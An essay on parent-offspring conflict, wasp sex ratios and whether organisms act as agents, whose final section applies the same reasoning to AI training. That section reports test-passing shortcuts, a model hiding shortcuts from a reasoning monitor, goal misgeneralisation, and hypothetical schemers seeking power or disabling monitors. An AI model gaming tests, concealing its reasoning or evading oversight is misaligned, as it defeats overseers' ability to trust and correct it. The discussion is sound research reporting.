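After birth, biologists can watch the supposed conflict. Infant baboons scream when their mothers push them off the nipple, and young chimpanzees whimper and cling for months. But Trivers predicted disagreement only in the period between the weaning date that is best for the mother and the later one that is best for the infant.

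Suppose milk in week t gives an infant 24 − t units of benefit, and each week of nursing does 8 units of harm to the mother's later young. The mother should stop after week 16, when the benefit no longer exceeds the harm. An infant whose later siblings share both its parents counts only half the harm, so it should stop after week 20, when the benefit has fallen to 4. A tantrum in week 18 would fit this prediction, but one in week 10 would not, because mother and infant should both still want nursing to continue. An observer who sees only the tantrum can't tell whether it falls in the period when their interests conflict.

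Patrick Bateson, who studied animal behaviour, made a broader objection in 1994. He repeated it in *Communication between Parents and Offspring* (Bateson, 2017), where he proposed calling visible quarrels "squabbling" to avoid confusing them with a conflict of evolutionary interests. In many mammals, mothers are aggressive at stages other than weaning, or not at all. Young rats come to prefer solid food and seem to wean themselves. A rat mother keeps producing milk for longer if researchers replace her pups with younger ones, so she responds to her pups' stage of development.

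An infant also has reason not to demand too much, because if it exhausts its mother it may lose the protection she would have given it after weaning. Bateson therefore expected mother and infant to monitor each other's condition, using begging and rejection to judge whether the infant is ready. Both may then favour weaning at nearly the same time.

A reply to Bateson the following year pointed out that a mother and infant can exchange useful information and still differ over the best amount of milk. Maestripieri (2002), in *Parent–Offspring Conflict in Primates*, agrees. This is correct, and it means that cooperation doesn't refute Trivers's theory, but it doesn't establish whether squabbling supports it.

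Jeanne Altmann, who studied wild baboons, suggested in 1980 that mothers reject infants to teach them when to suckle. An infant on the nipple gets in the way while its mother is feeding or walking, but much less when she is resting. It could learn to wait and still get as much milk, so mother and infant would be in conflict over when it suckles, but perhaps not over how much milk it gets. Barrett, Dunbar and Dunbar examined this possibility in eight wild mother-infant pairs in *Mother-infant contact as contingent behaviour in gelada baboons*.

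Signs of stress don't settle whether mother and offspring are in conflict either. Mandalaywala and colleagues reported in 2014 that free-ranging rhesus infants whose mothers rejected them more often had higher levels of stress hormones in their droppings. This shows that rejection is hard on infants, but it would be hard on them even if weaning at that date were best for them. In rats, weaning doesn't seem to stress the mother. *Mothers Do Not Show Increased Offspring Avoidance and Elevated Corticosterone Levels* reports an experiment in which mothers could get away from their pups. The mothers did not avoid their pups more during weaning, and their levels of corticosterone, a stress hormone, did not rise.

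### Do tantrums work?

If infants use tantrums to get more than their mothers would otherwise give, tantrums should sometimes succeed. Cera, Araujo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Monkey Meltdowns* with 213 hours of film of 12 wild capuchin monkeys in Brazil, from birth to 18 months. The infants asked to nurse or to ride on their mothers 550 times. Mothers refused only 47 times, and 31 of the refusals led to a tantrum.

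In Cera and colleagues' counts, infants got what they wanted after 19 of the 31 tantrums and after none of the 16 refusals without one. This suggests that tantrums helped, although the paper concludes that they did not significantly increase an infant's chance of getting care. The statistical test did not compare having a tantrum with having none. It compared tantrums of different lengths and intensities, and found that longer or more intense ones were no more successful.

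However, the raw comparison may exaggerate the effect. A mild tantrum could be little more than calling and approaching the mother again, so an infant that gave up and wandered off would count as a failure without a tantrum. The film shows that persistent infants often got their way, but it does not show whether screaming helped them or whether their mothers lost anything by giving in.

### The cost to the next pregnancy

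In monkeys, extra nursing is most likely to hurt the mother by delaying her next pregnancy. Maestripieri describes a study by Montserrat Gomendio of rhesus infants between 4 and 12 months old. When mothers began mating again, they rejected their infants more often. The infants tried harder to reach the nipple, but the number of times they succeeded hardly changed. Gomendio took this as evidence against Trivers's theory, since the mothers' investment didn't drop when they and their infants squabbled most. Maestripieri replies that if both sides try harder, their efforts may cancel out, as they partly do in the blood sugar example.

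That could be true, but a theory that can explain both a drop and no drop needs another test. Time on the nipple is also a rough measure of how much milk an infant gets. *Age‐Trajectory of Mother–Infant Relationships in Wild Assamese Macaques* notes that observers often can't tell whether an infant is suckling or just holding the nipple in its mouth.

Another rhesus study, *Reproductive consequences of maternal care patterns during estrus among free-ranging rhesus monkeys*, looked more directly at how nursing affects a mother's chance of conceiving again. It followed 24 experienced mothers through the 1990 mating season. Those that rejected their infants more and suckled them less when they resumed mating were more likely to conceive. This suggests that an infant that gets more milk may delay the birth of its next sibling. But the mothers chose how much to nurse, and those in good condition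 may both have been more likely to conceive and have had well-grown infants that needed less milk.

The largest data set comes from wild mandrills. In *Infant presence and mother-infant conflict predict fetal loss in wild mandrills*, Smit, Roura-Torres and colleagues (2026) used 11 years of records covering 356 pregnancies in 117 females. Females that conceived while caring for an infant under a year old lost 26 of 101 pregnancies (26 per cent), compared with 14 per cent of all pregnancies in the main analysis. Pregnant mothers also rejected young infants more often than other mothers did.

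Mothers whose infants had more tantrums were more likely to lose the fetus. Smit and colleagues suggest that infants could use tantrums to delay the birth of a rival. If so, tantrums would do the mother serious harm and be a good example of conflict. But the mother's poor condition might explain both, by leaving her infant hungry and distressed and causing her pregnancy to fail. In that case, Smit and colleagues would expect her care to differ in other ways too, but neither nursing nor carrying predicted fetal loss. This is some evidence against poor condition as the explanation, although the analysis included only 25 losses.

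It is also uncertain how much a mother loses when the fetus dies. Over about three years, females that had lost a fetus raised an average of 1.8 infants to the age of six months, counting the infant they already had. Females whose next infant was born but died early raised 1.4, though there were only eight of them. Ending a pregnancy that is likely to fail anyway may be the mother's best choice. The infant she already had may have changed her circumstances without making her act against her own interests.

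Mothers seem to be in control when a younger sibling is born. *An early-life challenge*, an earlier study of wild mandrills, found that nursing and carrying stopped abruptly at the birth and that the older offspring had no more tantrums than before. An infant gains nothing by protesting if it can't change the outcome, so a lack of tantrums is weak evidence of agreement, just as tantrums are weak evidence of conflict.

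### Changing one side's control

Maestripieri reports an argument that only a win for the offspring can clearly demonstrate conflict, because the mother is so much more powerful that she would be expected to get her way anyway. That standard is too strict if researchers can alter what one side controls. As with birds, they would need to show that changing investment from its usual level helps one party and harms the other, counting the mother's later young as well as the survival of the present ones.

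To measure how much nursing delays a mother's next conception, researchers could give randomly chosen infants extra milk from another source and see whether their mothers conceived sooner. They would also have to extend or shorten nursing itself to learn whether infants benefit from nursing for longer than their mothers would allow. Such an experiment would be difficult with wild monkeys but feasible with rats, since rat mothers nurse for longer when researchers replace their pups with younger ones.

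Mice offer the most direct test for pregnancy, because researchers can already delete the copy of *Igf2* a fetus inherits from its father to reduce its growth. If conflict over growth matters, mothers carrying whole litters of these pups should save resources and raise more young in later litters. But the stunted pups may lose far more than their mothers gain, since deleting the gene reduces growth by much more than a small disagreement between mother and pup would involve. A fairer test would reduce the gene's activity slightly and look for a range in which the pups did worse while their mothers left more descendants over their lifetimes.

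## Why did the reasoning predict well, and did it need organisms to have goals?

Strategic reasoning predicted the sex ratios of wasps much better than it predicted the sex of red deer calves or how parents feed their chicks. As Seger and Stubblefield point out, a model of sex ratios has to specify the limits on what a parent can produce and how each possible mix of offspring affects fitness. The table splits these requirements into seven features and applies them to four cases.

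| Feature | Fig wasps | Jewel wasps | Red deer | Begging chicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers can measure something close to fitness | Yes | Yes | With lifetime records | Rarely |
| One party controls the trait | Mostly the mother | Mostly the mother | Unclear | No |
| Options are few and easy to measure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Selection is strong and long-standing | For having few sons, less so for fine adjustment | For having few sons, less so for fine adjustment | Unknown | Unknown |
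| Reliable cues exist | For rivals, but not their species | For eggs on the host, but not for relatedness to a mate | For present condition, less so for future food | Begging is a rough guide to hunger |
| The machinery allows adjustment | Yes | Yes, while sperm lasts | Uncertain | Parents can choose whom to feed |
| Others' behaviour pushes the trait back to a stable point | Yes | Yes | For the population's overall ratio | Depends on who controls the food |

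Some of these features help the animal match the prediction, while others only help a biologist check it. A red deer calf is either male or female, so the hind has only two options, which are easy to count. Even so, dominant hinds stopped having more sons once the population became dense.

Comparisons within one species are the most informative, because most features stay the same. A jewel wasp mother adjusts her sex ratio to the eggs already on a host, but not to whether she mated with her brother. She has the same machinery and the same control over fertilisation in both situations, so the most likely difference is that she has no reliable cue to relatedness. A long history of selection does not make up for a missing cue. *Ceratosolen arabicus* still responds to foundresses of the wrong species after hundreds of generations of sharing figs with them, whereas spider mites evolved the predicted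 average sex ratios in far fewer generations.

Predictions about parents and offspring are less precise mainly because both have some control over the outcome. When parent and chick can both influence how much food the chick gets, the theory by itself gives only a range of amounts.

This list comes from cases whose results were already known, and four cases can't show which of the seven features matter most. A proper test would require scoring many species on these features before measuring how well the predictions fit.

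### Why populations settle where they do

A successful prediction can support three quite different claims.

1. The population settles at the predicted equilibrium.
2. Individuals respond to their circumstances as the model says they should.
3. Individuals represent a goal and act in order to achieve it.

The evidence often supports the first claim and partly supports the second. It gives no support to the third.

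The philosopher Elliott Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, used Fisher's argument to show how the first claim can be true and explanatory on its own. A historical explanation of why a species has equal numbers of sons and daughters would describe its ancestors' sex ratio, the mutations that arose and how fast each spread. Fisher's argument leaves out these details and shows that the population would have ended up near an equal ratio from almost any starting point, because members of the scarcer sex would have had more offspring on average.

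This helps to explain how biologists could predict so well while knowing so little about genes. Silversides and platyfish determine sex in different ways, but a biologist who knew neither mechanism could have predicted that a population of either fish with a biased sex ratio would move towards an equal one. The biologist could not have worked out from the same argument how long the change would take, and it may take hundreds of generations. The argument also fails if the population has no inherited variation for selection to act on.

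Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, applies Sober's idea to optimality models in general. To explain a trait, such a model has to show that the trait is the best one available and give a reason to expect the population to reach it. One of Rice's examples is Geoffrey Parker's work on dung flies. A male fertilises more eggs the longer he copulates, but each extra minute adds less than the one before and delays his search for the next female. Searching and guarding take 156 minutes per mating on average. Parker calculated that a male would fertilise the most eggs per minute by copulating for 41 minutes, and the observed average was 36 minutes. The calculation explains the average only if we also assume that fertilising eggs faster raises fitness and that luck and genetic constraints did not keep the population from the best value.

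Rice argues that many of these models explain without accurately representing any causes. This seems too strong for Fisher's argument, which leaves out the history but depends on a real cause that makes the history irrelevant, the greater reproductive success of the scarcer sex. Rice more convincingly warns that biologists often present the models misleadingly, as decisions that individual organisms face. The models include individuals only in aggregate, and each strategy's payoff is an average over all the organisms that follow it.

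### Do individuals follow the model, and do they have goals?

A population can therefore reach its equilibrium without each mother following the best strategy. The second claim needs evidence about individuals, and that evidence is mixed. In wild jewel wasps, the proportion of sons a mother lays on a host varies with her share of the eggs there, as the theory predicts. But laboratory strains differ in how well they fit the predictions, and some of the sex ratio adjustment in fig wasps happens because mothers lay sons first and run out of room for daughters.

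A rule like that can look like planning. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) gives the example of *Portia* spiders, which make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey. They appear to scan the ground before setting out, and they keep going after the prey is out of sight. Experiments showed that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. Explaining the detour by a plan would be wrong about how the spider navigates, even if the plan correctly predicted the route.

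Researchers need a different kind of experiment to find out whether an animal has a goal. Okasha describes a test by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, in which a rat learns to press a lever for food and researchers then make the food unattractive to it. If the rat stops pressing, its behaviour depended on wanting the food, whereas a rat that continues is acting from habit. Dickinson also requires the animal to learn that a different action has started to produce the food, a requirement Okasha considers too strict.

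The sex ratio experiments did nothing like this. They changed the number of rivals or the eggs on a host, and a fixed response to a cue would explain the results as well as a goal would. A wasp is also unlikely to learn whether an extra son brought her more grandchildren. A fig wasp usually dies before her offspring mate, and a jewel wasp's young emerge about two weeks after she lays.

Whether a wasp is an agent depends partly on what "agent" means. Okasha distinguishes four meanings in a 2024 podcast interview, Big Biology's *Does a porpoise have a purpose?* An intentional agent, the most demanding kind, has a mental representation of what it is trying to achieve. For economists, a rational agent is anything that chooses consistently. In artificial intelligence research, an intelligent agent is anything that senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour accordingly, which could include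 a thermostat. A minimal agent does things, rather than having things happen to it. A jewel wasp is clearly both an intelligent agent and a minimal agent in these senses. Okasha thinks that no invertebrate is literally an intentional agent, but he accepts that this is partly an empirical question and that research on problem-solving in bees is a real challenge to his view.

Birds and mammals are more likely to have goals. Scrub jays, for example, delay hiding food when other birds are watching, and some researchers argue that only beliefs and desires can explain such behaviour. Trivers's theory does not rely on animals having goals, however. An infant monkey that screams for milk may well want milk, but the theory concerns whether getting the milk increases the infant's fitness at its mother's expense, and the infant need not want that or know about it.

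### When can we treat an organism as one agent?

Okasha's main condition for treating an evolved organism as if it were an agent is unity of purpose. A person has it if their goals fit together and their actions tend to further those goals. An organism has something similar if its traits evolved because they all contribute to its fitness.

Parts of an organism can break this unity. In some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, genes on the X chromosome disrupt the production of sperm carrying a Y. This benefits the X chromosome but leaves the male with far fewer working sperm. Parasites can also break the unity. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, allowing the fluke to complete its life cycle. A biologist could not explain either case by asking what the fly or the ant was trying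 to achieve. Such cases are exceptions because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing internal conflict, including the fair segregation of chromosomes.

The condition explains why the question of what a mammal fetus would choose had no single answer. Selection on the genes from its mother favoured a different amount of food than selection on the genes from its father.

Wilson doubts that the condition can do everything Okasha uses it for. People count as agents despite their conflicting motives. Some plants carry mitochondrial genes that make them male-sterile, and Wilson points out that we could still call the plant a single agent that tolerates what these genes do. If unity comes in degrees, we can't use it to decide exactly when to stop treating an organism as an agent. That is true, but a rougher test is enough for making predictions. We can ask whether the best choice differs between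 genes in the same body. It is the same for most of a wasp mother's genes but differs among a fetus's imprinted genes.

Okasha also suggests that people may project goals onto nature. A firefly's mating display, a tadpole's growth into a frog and the immune system's production of new cells work in quite different ways. We may group them together only because each seems to us aimed at something. This suggestion concerns goal-directed processes in general. Okasha is more favourable to treating organisms as agents when explaining why their traits evolved, because most organisms really do have the unity of purpose this presupposes.

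### Do organisms maximise fitness?

The biologists Alan Grafen, Andy Gardner and Stuart West defend a bolder use of agent language. Okasha quotes Grafen as describing an organism's traits as an "instrument" that it wields "in pursuit of a maximand", the quantity it is trying to maximise. West and Gardner call inclusive fitness the objective of social behaviour. Inclusive fitness counts an individual's effects on its own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness.

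Grafen has tried to give this view a mathematical foundation, but according to Wilson, Okasha concludes that no theory justifies the general claim that selection maximises fitness. In the example of the selfish chicks, selection left every chick worse off than before. Each chick still does the best it can given what the others do, but that is just what evolutionary stability means. Calling the chicks maximisers on that basis adds no reason to expect a real population to reach a stable state.

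In 1998, Sober pointed out that selection and rational deliberation can favour different choices. Suppose helping a partner lowers the helper's fitness by 1 unit and raises the partner's by 3. Whatever the partner does, an individual is 1 unit better off not helping. On one common view of rationality, it should therefore refuse. But suppose helpers tend to meet helpers, so that 70 per cent of helpers' partners help them, compared with 30 per cent of non-helpers' partners. Helpers then gain 1.1 units on average and non-helpers 0.9, so helping spreads. Sober acknowledged that the contrast depends on this view of rationality. An agent who took her own choice as evidence of what her partner would do could decide to help.

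The same issue arises for wasps whose neighbours are close relatives. Suppose two mothers each lay twelve eggs on the same host, with one son apiece. Under the earlier scoring for local mate competition, each scores 22. If only one mother switches to two sons, she scores 24, but if both switch, each scores 20. A mother who takes her neighbour's behaviour as given should therefore switch. But if the two are genetically identical, a gene that makes one switch will make the other switch too, and it will spread less than a gene that keeps both at one son. To get the right answer by strategic reasoning, a biologist has to specify either that the mother cares about her relative's offspring or that their choices are correlated.

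Sober also discussed games that two players repeat a known number of times. Suppose the helping game lasts ten rounds. If each player helps in the first round and then copies the other's previous move, both score 20. A perfectly rational player might reason that helping in the last round is pointless, so helping in the ninth is pointless too, and so on back to the first. Selection involves no such reasoning and acts only on variants that exist. A mutant that never helps scores 3 against these players and disappears. A mutant that refuses only in the last round would score 21 and spread, but until it arises, the population keeps helping.

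### What does the agent add to the equations?

The formulas for sex ratios give the same numbers whether or not anyone imagines a wasp choosing. The usual defence of imagining it is that it saves time. The biologist David Queller gives an example in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a discussion of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's book of the same name. Suppose a gene gives a full sibling one extra offspring but leaves a half sibling with three fewer. An agent that valued relatives by relatedness would gain 1/2 and lose 3/4, so selection will not favour the gene. A full genetic model would take much longer to give the same answer.

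The history of Hamilton's formula shows both the benefit of strategic reasoning and the need to check it. Biologists came close to the right sex ratio for wasps by counting grandchildren as a mother might, but they had to follow the genes to find the correction for inbreeding.

Asking who is choosing also draws attention to assumptions behind the equations. A mother wasp and her mate have different best sex ratios, and biologists can't work out from the algebra which of them controls fertilisation. Okasha thinks agent language also helps by conveying that an organism's traits work together, since a goal belongs to the whole organism, whereas a function belongs to a single trait.

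Godfrey-Smith accepts that this way of thinking can be useful but calls it "something of a trap". In reply to Dennett and colleagues, he says he does not object to adaptation or optimality, but to the idea that evolution is fundamentally a contest between agents, such as selfish genes, that persist and collect the benefits. His example has two genes, A and B, in an asexual species. Each makes its carrier produce a chemical that helps its neighbours, and any individual with both genes dies. If carriers of A live beside carriers of B, while individuals with neither gene live beside one another, both genes spread, even though the help from A's carriers never reaches another copy of A. Someone who looked for a gene that was secretly helping its own copies would find none, and might wrongly expect the helping to disappear.

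The example counts against one explanation in terms of agents, but another works well enough, since each side benefits from living beside partners that help it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that Godfrey-Smith's book gave no cases of biologists misled by agent language. Veit (2021) takes up that challenge in *Agential thinking* and stresses how hard it is to resist thinking in terms of agents. In a 1944 experiment, people who watched a film of two triangles and a circle moving about attributed intentions to the shapes.

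Research on families and sex ratios offers some milder cases of the kind Dennett asked for. In some fig wasp species, much of the rise in the proportion of sons in crowded figs came from mothers laying fewer eggs, although it was natural to suppose that they were responding to rivals. Only experimenters who doubted that the mothers were counting rivals had a reason to look for the wasps' rule of laying sons first. A weaning tantrum looks so much like a conflict of interests that observers could easily treat it as evidence of one.

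## What would a trained AI system need to share with these cases?

Training an AI system resembles natural selection in that behaviour that works becomes more common. A modern system contains numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the system attempts a task many times and a grader, usually another program, scores each attempt. The training program repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly to make the choices that led to high scores more likely. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand, so a natural way to predict it is to ask what the system would choose if it aimed to maximise its score.

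Biologists made their best predictions when features such as reliable cues and control by one party were present. Researchers could check for the same features in a trained system.

| Feature | What would show that a trained system has it |
|---|---|
| A measure close to fitness | Researchers have the scores that actually drove the changes, not just a description of what the developers wanted |
| One party in control | Behaviour follows a single score, and other stages of training make little difference |
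| Few, measurable options | Researchers can list the possible actions or reliably sort them into a few kinds |
| Strong, long-standing selection | Scores differ clearly between the options, and training continues until behaviour stops changing |
| Reliable cues | The system's behaviour changes when only the relevant cue changes |
| Machinery that allows adjustment | Training the system directly on the predicted behaviour produces it |
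| A push back to a stable point | Training leads to the predicted behaviour from starting points on either side of it |

The first feature is easier to establish than in biology, because a computer can record every score. Control and options are harder to establish for language models. They learn to imitate human text before any reinforcement learning begins, and then often train on several scores. They can also write almost anything, whereas a wasp laying twenty eggs has only 21 options, from no sons to twenty.

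### How often should a poker player bluff?

Self-play in two-player zero-sum games is the closest match to the sex ratio cases. In self-play, a system trains against copies of itself, and in a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. The value of a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) depends on the other player's policy, just as the value of a son depends on how many sons other mothers have.

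Suppose two poker players have each put one chip into the pot. Player A has either the best hand or the worst, with equal probability, and player B has a hand in between. A can bet one more chip. If A does, B can match the bet (call) or give up the pot (fold). A should always bet with the best hand, but it is less obvious how often A should bluff by betting with the worst.

- If A never bluffs, B can fold whenever A bets. A wins one chip with the best hand and loses one with the worst, and so breaks even.
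- If A always bluffs, B can call every time. A then wins or loses two chips, and again breaks even.
- If A bluffs with a third of the bad hands, A wins a third of a chip per hand on average, whatever B does. No other policy guarantees as much.

A policy's exploitability is how much the best possible opponent gains from its mistakes. Here, it is a third of a chip per hand if A never bluffs or always bluffs, and zero if A bluffs a third of the time. For a pair of policies, researchers combine the two players' figures. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) notes that the combined figure is zero if and only if the pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

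B's best policy is to call two thirds of the time. A then loses one chip on average with a bad hand, whether or not A bluffs. Similarly, once the sexes are equally common, a mother does equally well by producing sons or daughters.

Computer scientists have come very close to equilibrium in a full-sized game. *Heads-up limit poker is solved* (2017) reports that a program called Cepheus has essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em, the smallest variant of poker that people play. Lecture slides from Swarthmore College put its exploitability below a thousandth of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per game. In University of Alberta's *Poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015), Michael Bowling, one of the program's creators, says that a perfect opponent could play 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years and still not be sure that its winnings weren't luck. Over those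 61 million or so hands, the opponent could expect to win at most about 61,000 big blinds.

This is a closer match to an equilibrium than biologists have found in any wasp. But the programmers designed the algorithm to approach an equilibrium, so its success doesn't mean that training usually will.

### Does self-play settle down?

In Fisher's argument, extra sons directly reduce the value of having sons. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's response corrects the overuse of a move. A player who chooses rock too often makes paper more valuable, more paper makes scissors more valuable, and more scissors makes rock valuable again, so play can circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it.

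*GARIP* (2026) reports this problem. After 5,000 steps of plain self-play in rock-paper-scissors, exploitability was 1.999 out of a maximum of 2, about as bad as always playing the same move. A method that keeps pulling the policy towards a running average of earlier policies reduced exploitability to 0.0003. In this case, the training method supplies part of the push towards the stable point.

The method can be simple. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) calculated exact exploitability in five large games over more than 7,000 training runs, and found that algorithms designed for imperfect-information games did no better than general-purpose ones. However, one of the general-purpose algorithms includes a pull towards playing every move equally often.

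An exact calculation requires working through the whole game, which is impossible for games as large as Go. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead trained a second system to beat the one being tested. The second system learned to exploit an agent built with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning board games by self-play. This test can show that a policy is far from equilibrium but can't prove that it is close, because the trained opponent may miss some weaknesses.

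Several strong systems fail even this test. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against policies from every method compared. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a Pokémon-playing agent that was competitive against fixed opponents but did worse against one that had information about how it chose its moves. A good record against familiar opponents is therefore weak evidence that a system is playing an equilibrium strategy.

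### Language models that play against themselves

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified three-card poker) and a negotiation game. At three points in training, the model won between 50.9 and 52.3 per cent of games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. A model that trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, won no games against it at first and 62.5 per cent by the end.

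Neither result shows how close the models came to equilibrium. Two players who always choose rock also tie, and a model can beat a fixed opponent by learning that opponent's mistakes. The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likens the strategies learned in this self-play to an equilibrium, but the main results are win rates and scores on reasoning tests, not exploitability. One small model's average on the reasoning tests rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. This gain may matter more to its developers than its skill at poker, but nobody could have derived it from the equilibrium of the games.

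Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, came closer to measuring exploitability. They penalised two small language models for any gains a set of hostile opponents made against them. At the best point in training, these opponents gained nothing in Kuhn poker, but an opponent outside the set might still have found a weakness.

A model can also be scored on exploitability. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), a model reads a table of payoffs and proposes policies for both players, and it scores higher the less exploitable the pair is. This rewards the model for finding an equilibrium, but no rival pushes it toward one. The paper reports that scoring each answer as both players in self-play doesn't work, because the two adjustments cancel out.

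### When the score is fixed

Many of the tasks used to train language models have no opponent. For example, a program may test the model's code and give it the same score no matter how often the model has written similar code before.

Suppose an honest solution passes the tests 70 per cent of the time, while a shortcut, such as writing in the exact answers the tests look for, passes 90 per cent of the time. The shortcut's advantage is 20 percentage points whether the model takes it in 1 per cent of attempts or 99 per cent. By contrast, the advantage of producing sons disappears as sons become common. If the scoring stays fixed, we can predict that the shortcut will spread once the model tries it, with no intermediate rate at which it should stop. Developers may change the tests, but only if they notice the shortcut.

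This went wrong by accident in a training run at Google, when a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, according to Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's safety report. Terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number not mentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning could have concluded that shortcuts were becoming less common.

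We would expect changes in this direction, since the model could still gain from taking shortcuts but was penalised for mentioning them. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. But this was one small run, unconnected to any production model, and nobody could have calculated the 36.4 per cent figure from the scoring rule.

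### Running right or collecting the coin?

A correct prediction of a system's behaviour doesn't establish what the system is aiming at, if anything. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and when the researchers moved it, the system often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of a system producing the right output for the wrong reason.

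Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The system remains competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what its developers intended. Running right and collecting the coin had earned the same score in training, so training did not favour one over the other. The fig wasps' rule of laying sons first is similar, because it suits an ordinary fig but not an extremely crowded one. Despite the name, goal misgeneralisation need not involve a goal, since running right could be just a habit.

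In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris apply strategic reasoning to an AI system's motivations. For each possible motivation, they ask what it would lead the system to do in training, and whether those actions would cause training to strengthen that motivation. Three kinds of motivation do equally well in their basic model.

- A fitness-seeker aims at reward, or at something else closely tied to what training strengthens.
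- A schemer wants something later, such as long-term power, and scores well so that its developers will put it into use.
- A patchwork of narrower drives and habits, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader, adds up to a high score.

All three can behave identically in training but very differently afterwards. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, suggests that a power-seeker might disable the systems that monitor it, while a patchwork would be unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar strategy competently.

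Mallen and Shlegeris have to use considerations other than selection to choose between the three. Many long-term goals are possible, which might make schemers more likely, but habits require less reasoning, which favours a patchwork. Nobody knows how much weight to give each consideration. One reader objected that counting possible goals is not an argument without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn.

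They also don't expect training to produce the highest-scoring behaviour, since many AI systems probably finish training without ever trying certain shortcuts. The follow-up adds that the model leaves out how systems might change their own motivations by reflecting on them, and that this could matter more than selection.

### Do trained systems seek reward?

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning would not produce systems that mainly value reward. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for picking up rubbish acquires routines for recognising rubbish, approaching it and putting it away, and it can do so without representing reward at all, just as a wasp need not represent grandchildren.

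Turner also argued that a system could hardly start seeking reward before it knew what reward was, but no longer relies on this argument for language models, because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

Others think reward-seeking is a serious possibility. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* considers both a system that aims to score highly on its training metric and one whose goals only correlated with high scores during training. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to favour attention to the grader, because doing what the grader rewards works on many tasks, while a habit such as running right works on few.

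Both sides agree that shortcuts alone don't settle the dispute. Turner distinguishes finding an unintended solution from wanting reward for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines fitness-seeking to exclude fixed habits, such as writing in the answers to faulty tests.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their method resembles Dickinson's test for goals in rats.

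Two copies of the same model trained on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If the model ignored the grader, or followed the leaders when the two disagreed, the first copy should break the promise no more often than the second.

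The models came from two stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. At the earlier stage, the model broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task and 24 per cent when it supposedly rewarded honesty. At the later stage, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

As a check, the researchers trained three other models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. It still applies only to the kinds of task tested, and the invented documents might have affected the models in some way other than by changing their beliefs about the grader.

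Højmark and colleagues also describe evidence from inside a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader during training, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training produces only fixed habits. They don't directly refute Turner, who denied that systems would value reward above all else, because a model can take account of its grader without valuing reward that highly. Højmark and colleagues' measure also doesn't distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect another goal.

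Mallen and Shlegeris describe a test that might distinguish a model that cares only about reward from one that wants to be released. Developers would offer the model a high reward for behaviour that would make them unwilling to release it. The first kind of model should accept, and the second should refuse. The offer would have to be credible, because models sometimes recognise such choices as tests and answer accordingly.
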